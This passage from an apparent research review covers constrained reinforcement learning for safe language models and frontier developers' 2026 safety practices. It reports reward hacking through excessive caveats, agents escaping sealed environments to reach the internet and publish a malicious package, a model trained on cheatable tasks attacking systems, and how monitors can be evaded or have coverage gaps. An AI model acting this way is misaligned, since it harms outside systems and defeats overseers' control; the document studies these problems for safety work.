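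Human annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 363.86 | 237.98 |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 268.31 |

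On the standard Elo scale, the human ratings mean that Beaver-v3's response would be more helpful in about 89 per cent of comparisons and safer in about 80 per cent.

These improvements are large, but they reflect the whole procedure, because the constraint, the separate labels and the adversarial prompts all changed at the same time. A tenth of the adversarial prompts from each round also went into the evaluation set, and a model trained on similar attacks should do well on those prompts whatever the training algorithm.

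Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's multiplier with fixed weights by training models on R − νC with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Training with the two lowest values sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and training with the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but they still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

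It is a little surprising that no fixed weight matched the Lagrangian method. If the multiplier settles at some value, training with that value as a fixed weight should in principle give much the same trade-off. The best weight may lie between the values tested, or changing the weight during training as the model changes may help. The experiment shows that the automatic update can replace a search over weights, which takes a lot of compute with language models, but it is weaker evidence that no fixed weight could have done as well.

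### Whether helpfulness and safety conflict

A constraint reduces the achievable reward only if it rules out some of the most rewarding behaviour. Dai and colleagues describe helpfulness and harmlessness as often contradictory. In *BeaverTails*, the same group reports that the helpfulness reward did not correlate significantly with the safety label. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) finds a positive correlation. It compares four methods by how often their responses beat those of the starting model.

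| Method | More helpful | More harmless | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Training with PPO on helpfulness alone also made the model safer. The paper takes this as evidence that helpfulness and safety tend to improve together in language, whereas in Safety-Gymnasium moving faster conflicts with avoiding collisions.

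The disagreement may come mostly from the prompts. A clear and accurate answer to a cooking question is usually also harmless, but the most complete answer to a question about making a weapon is the most harmful. A data set will therefore show more conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness if more of its prompts are dangerous requests.

PPO was a weak baseline, as it was in some Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It earned less reward than Safe RLHF even though it had no constraint to meet. Its weakness may explain some of the constrained methods' advantage.

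The paper that proposed PbCRL, a method that infers the constraint from people's preferences, compared it with other methods, including RLSF and Safe RLHF. PbCRL did best, although its lead over Safe RLHF in helpfulness was small. RLSF, a method for robots that infers from human feedback whether each step was safe or unsafe, was the only one with a positive average cost. Safety Gym's cost of 0 or 1 per step may suit language poorly, because a sentence is often harmful only in the context of the whole response.

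### Constraints against over-optimisation

Constraints are also used in RLHF to address over-optimisation, a problem separate from harmful content. A reward model only approximates what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training against it first improves the real quality of the responses and then makes them worse, while the score keeps rising.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) treated it as a constrained problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to apply their method to a single reward model:

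1. The researchers train language models on the reward model's score alone and plot the results against a "gold" model, a more trusted judge that stands in for human opinion.
2. They note the score at which quality stops improving, which they call the proxy point.
3. They repeat the runs and keep the most conservative proxy point.
4. A Lagrangian method then trains the final model to reach this score and go no further, while keeping it close to the starting model.

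For example, the reward score might rise from 0 to 10 in each of three runs, while the gold score peaks when the reward reaches 6 in the first run, 5.5 in the second and 6.4 in the third. The final model would then train only until its reward reached 5.5.

The method's weakness is that it needs a trusted judge. Using a panel of people makes the trial runs slow and expensive, while another model may have errors of its own. The proxy point is also specific to one reward model and one training setup, so a developer who changes either has to find it again.

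The problem persists in larger models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats to its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks. Restarting from before the score became misleading has a similar effect to stopping at the proxy point, but engineers had to notice the problem first.

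A learned cost model can be exploited in a similar way. A language model trained to reduce its cost may learn to produce responses that the cost model scores too low. Dai and colleagues partly guarded against this by collecting new labels and training new cost models in each round.

### Successors to Safe RLHF

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem with an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model, with weight β. For a fixed multiplier, this version has an exact solution, similar to the one that FOCOPS uses for robots:

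**new probability ∝ starting probability × exp((R − λC) / β).**

The formula can be used to calculate the multiplier before training, instead of adjusting it during training as the policy overshoots the cost limit. Suppose the starting model gives a full answer (reward 2, cost 1) half the time and refuses (reward 0, cost −1) the other half. If the limit on average cost is −0.9, at most 5 per cent of responses can be full answers. With β = 1, a full answer has a weight of e^(2 − λ) and a refusal has a weight of e^λ. The ratio of these weights must be 1 to 19, which gives λ ≈ 2.47. A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so a program would have to estimate the multiplier from a sample.

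SafeDPO (2025) avoids reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* describes it as solving the safety-constrained problem with supervised learning, which removes the alternating updates that cause oscillation. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation. This could let a developer adjust the trade-off without retraining.

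HC-RLHF (2025), by Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the plain limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. This matters because a test sample can look safe by luck. Suppose the costs in a sample average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 3, and the limit is zero. With 400 responses, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.05, so the evidence is insufficient. With 900 responses, it is about −0.04, and the model passes. RAD (2026), a later method from the same group, constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can account for rare bad answers that don't show up in an average.

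The instability of Lagrangian methods also appears in language model training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers release the final model from training, so a guarantee that does not cover that model is of limited use. The paper uses an "optimistic" update, which in its usual form doubles the latest gradient and subtracts the previous one. If the excess cost has just fallen from 10 to 6, the multiplier responds as if the excess were 2. This damps the swings much as the derivative term in PID control does, although in the PID rule by Stooke and colleagues that term ignores falling costs.

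*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. A fixed weight on all costs keeps pushing a model towards refusal even when it is already safe, which is the problem Lagrangian methods were meant to solve. A fixed penalty can avoid this if it applies only to the excess over the cost limit, because it then has no effect once the model is within the limit.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. It reports that, across five benchmarks, the extended method balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other training methods tested, and clearly better than ordinary RLHF.

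The benchmark algorithms therefore started a line of research that is still active, but the experiments whose model sizes are known used small models. Alpaca-7B was already modest in size in 2023, and Pythia-70m is tiny. Neither can plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, and the most serious incidents of 2026 began during such tasks.

### What frontier developers describe

Large companies have long trained their models for both helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic used adversarial safety prompts in RLHF, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of developers setting the weights between different scores by hand. Setting the weights by hand amounts to using a fixed penalty, and Safe RLHF offered a way to set them automatically.

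In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of its most capable models. It says that a developer should have to document the safety of such a training run before continuing it. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

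*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists the main measures, two of which resemble parts of a constrained method. OpenAI recommends that the programs that score a model penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. This penalty is part of the reward, and nothing in the article suggests that its weight adjusts automatically. OpenAI also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. These thresholds are limits, but exceeding one stops the run, whereas a multiplier would change what the model learns.

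People make the final decision in this scheme. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety documents, and each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

Anthropic's August post mentions no cost constraint, and the main measures in OpenAI's guidelines include neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a limit on expected cost. These omissions are weak evidence about whether the companies use Lagrangian methods, because posts about security and policy rarely describe how a developer combines its reward signals, and companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private. Good public evidence shows that researchers apply constrained reinforcement learning to small language models, but these documents contain no evidence that it is used to train the largest ones.

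### The 2019 forecast and the incidents of 2026

Most walking robots learned in simulation, contrary to the forecast by Ray and colleagues that training would move into the real world. Language model agents are a better test of the forecast because they work with software, websites and people.

In 2026, agents from two companies acted on outside systems without permission.

| Incident | Phase | How the agents got out |
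|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | An unknown flaw in a sealed environment |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Evaluation | A testing partner had left internet access open by mistake |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | An error in the network's configuration |

The July incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the worst of the Anthropic incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had a narrow exercise to solve, and Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued goals beyond the task.

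Only the September incident happened during training, so it is the closest to what Ray and colleagues meant by unsafe exploration. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a research model in training bypassed network barriers and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

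These events support part of the forecast. A trial-and-error learner did reach the real world, and the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. But the agents got out because of faults in environments that were supposed to be closed, not because anyone had decided to train on live systems when simulation was inadequate.

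The companies also responded by moving training further from the real world. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access barred. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Robotics laboratories similarly chose to train walking robots in simulation. A software environment is harder to seal than a physics simulator, because an agent that writes and runs real code may find a way out.

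Anthropic addressed the rewards as well as the barriers. It had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. After the incidents, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In tests where another language model simulated the computer systems, the trained model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several public models. This is good evidence that badly designed rewards can lead to dangerous behaviour, but it does not show that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic's later assessment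 found no single root cause for the reasoning errors behind those incidents.

A separate cost signal would help against such cheating only if its designers had thought to cover it, but fixing the environments removes the incentive to cheat.

By December, InfoCom reports, OpenAI's leaders had proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as confidence in safety techniques grows, but a company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before crossing a threshold. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. They would apply to a model's capability, whereas a CMDP limits how often a policy does something unsafe.

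### Classifiers that work like shields

The filters around the models are the clearest parallel with the benchmarks. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the computer carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Its released models also have classifiers that check requests and responses for prohibited cyber activity. Like a shield, these filters act when the model is used and do not change its policy.

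They differ from the shields for robots in two ways. First, they lack a guarantee. A barrier function is guaranteed to keep a cart away from a wall if the equations are right, but no equations describe which computer commands are harmful. Like the safety layer by Dalal and colleagues, the classifier learns from examples, so it can make mistakes.

The second is that a language model can influence its filter, whereas a robot's policy has no comparable way to change the result of a distance calculation. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the three main incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious package, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor's verdict relied on that claim.

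In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, simulated robots learned to need fewer corrections when they received a small penalty for each action the filter corrected. A language model given the same penalty might learn to avoid detection instead. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

OpenAI's monitoring is mostly slower than a shield. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The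 system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. IT之家 describes a later control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. An agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, so the monitoring limits harm more than it prevents it.

One advantage of slower monitoring is that it can consider many actions together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and that OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. A filter that examines one command at a time cannot assess a whole sequence, and neither can a safety layer that predicts one step ahead.

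A filter also protects only the systems it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an 11-month gap in Anthropic's classifier coverage. The Straits Times reported that in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

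### Why a cost limit fits these incidents poorly

Expected cost is a poor measure of events this rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew of, which involved seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, that is about one in 69 million. At that rate, training in batches of 10,000 episodes would produce one such event in about 6,900 batches. The measured cost would almost always be zero, so the multiplier would have no cost to respond to.

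Developers could make the events more frequent by recreating the conditions that led to them. When Anthropic rebuilt the malicious package scenario as a test, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. A Lagrangian method would have plenty of data to learn from at those rates. What the models learned might not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.
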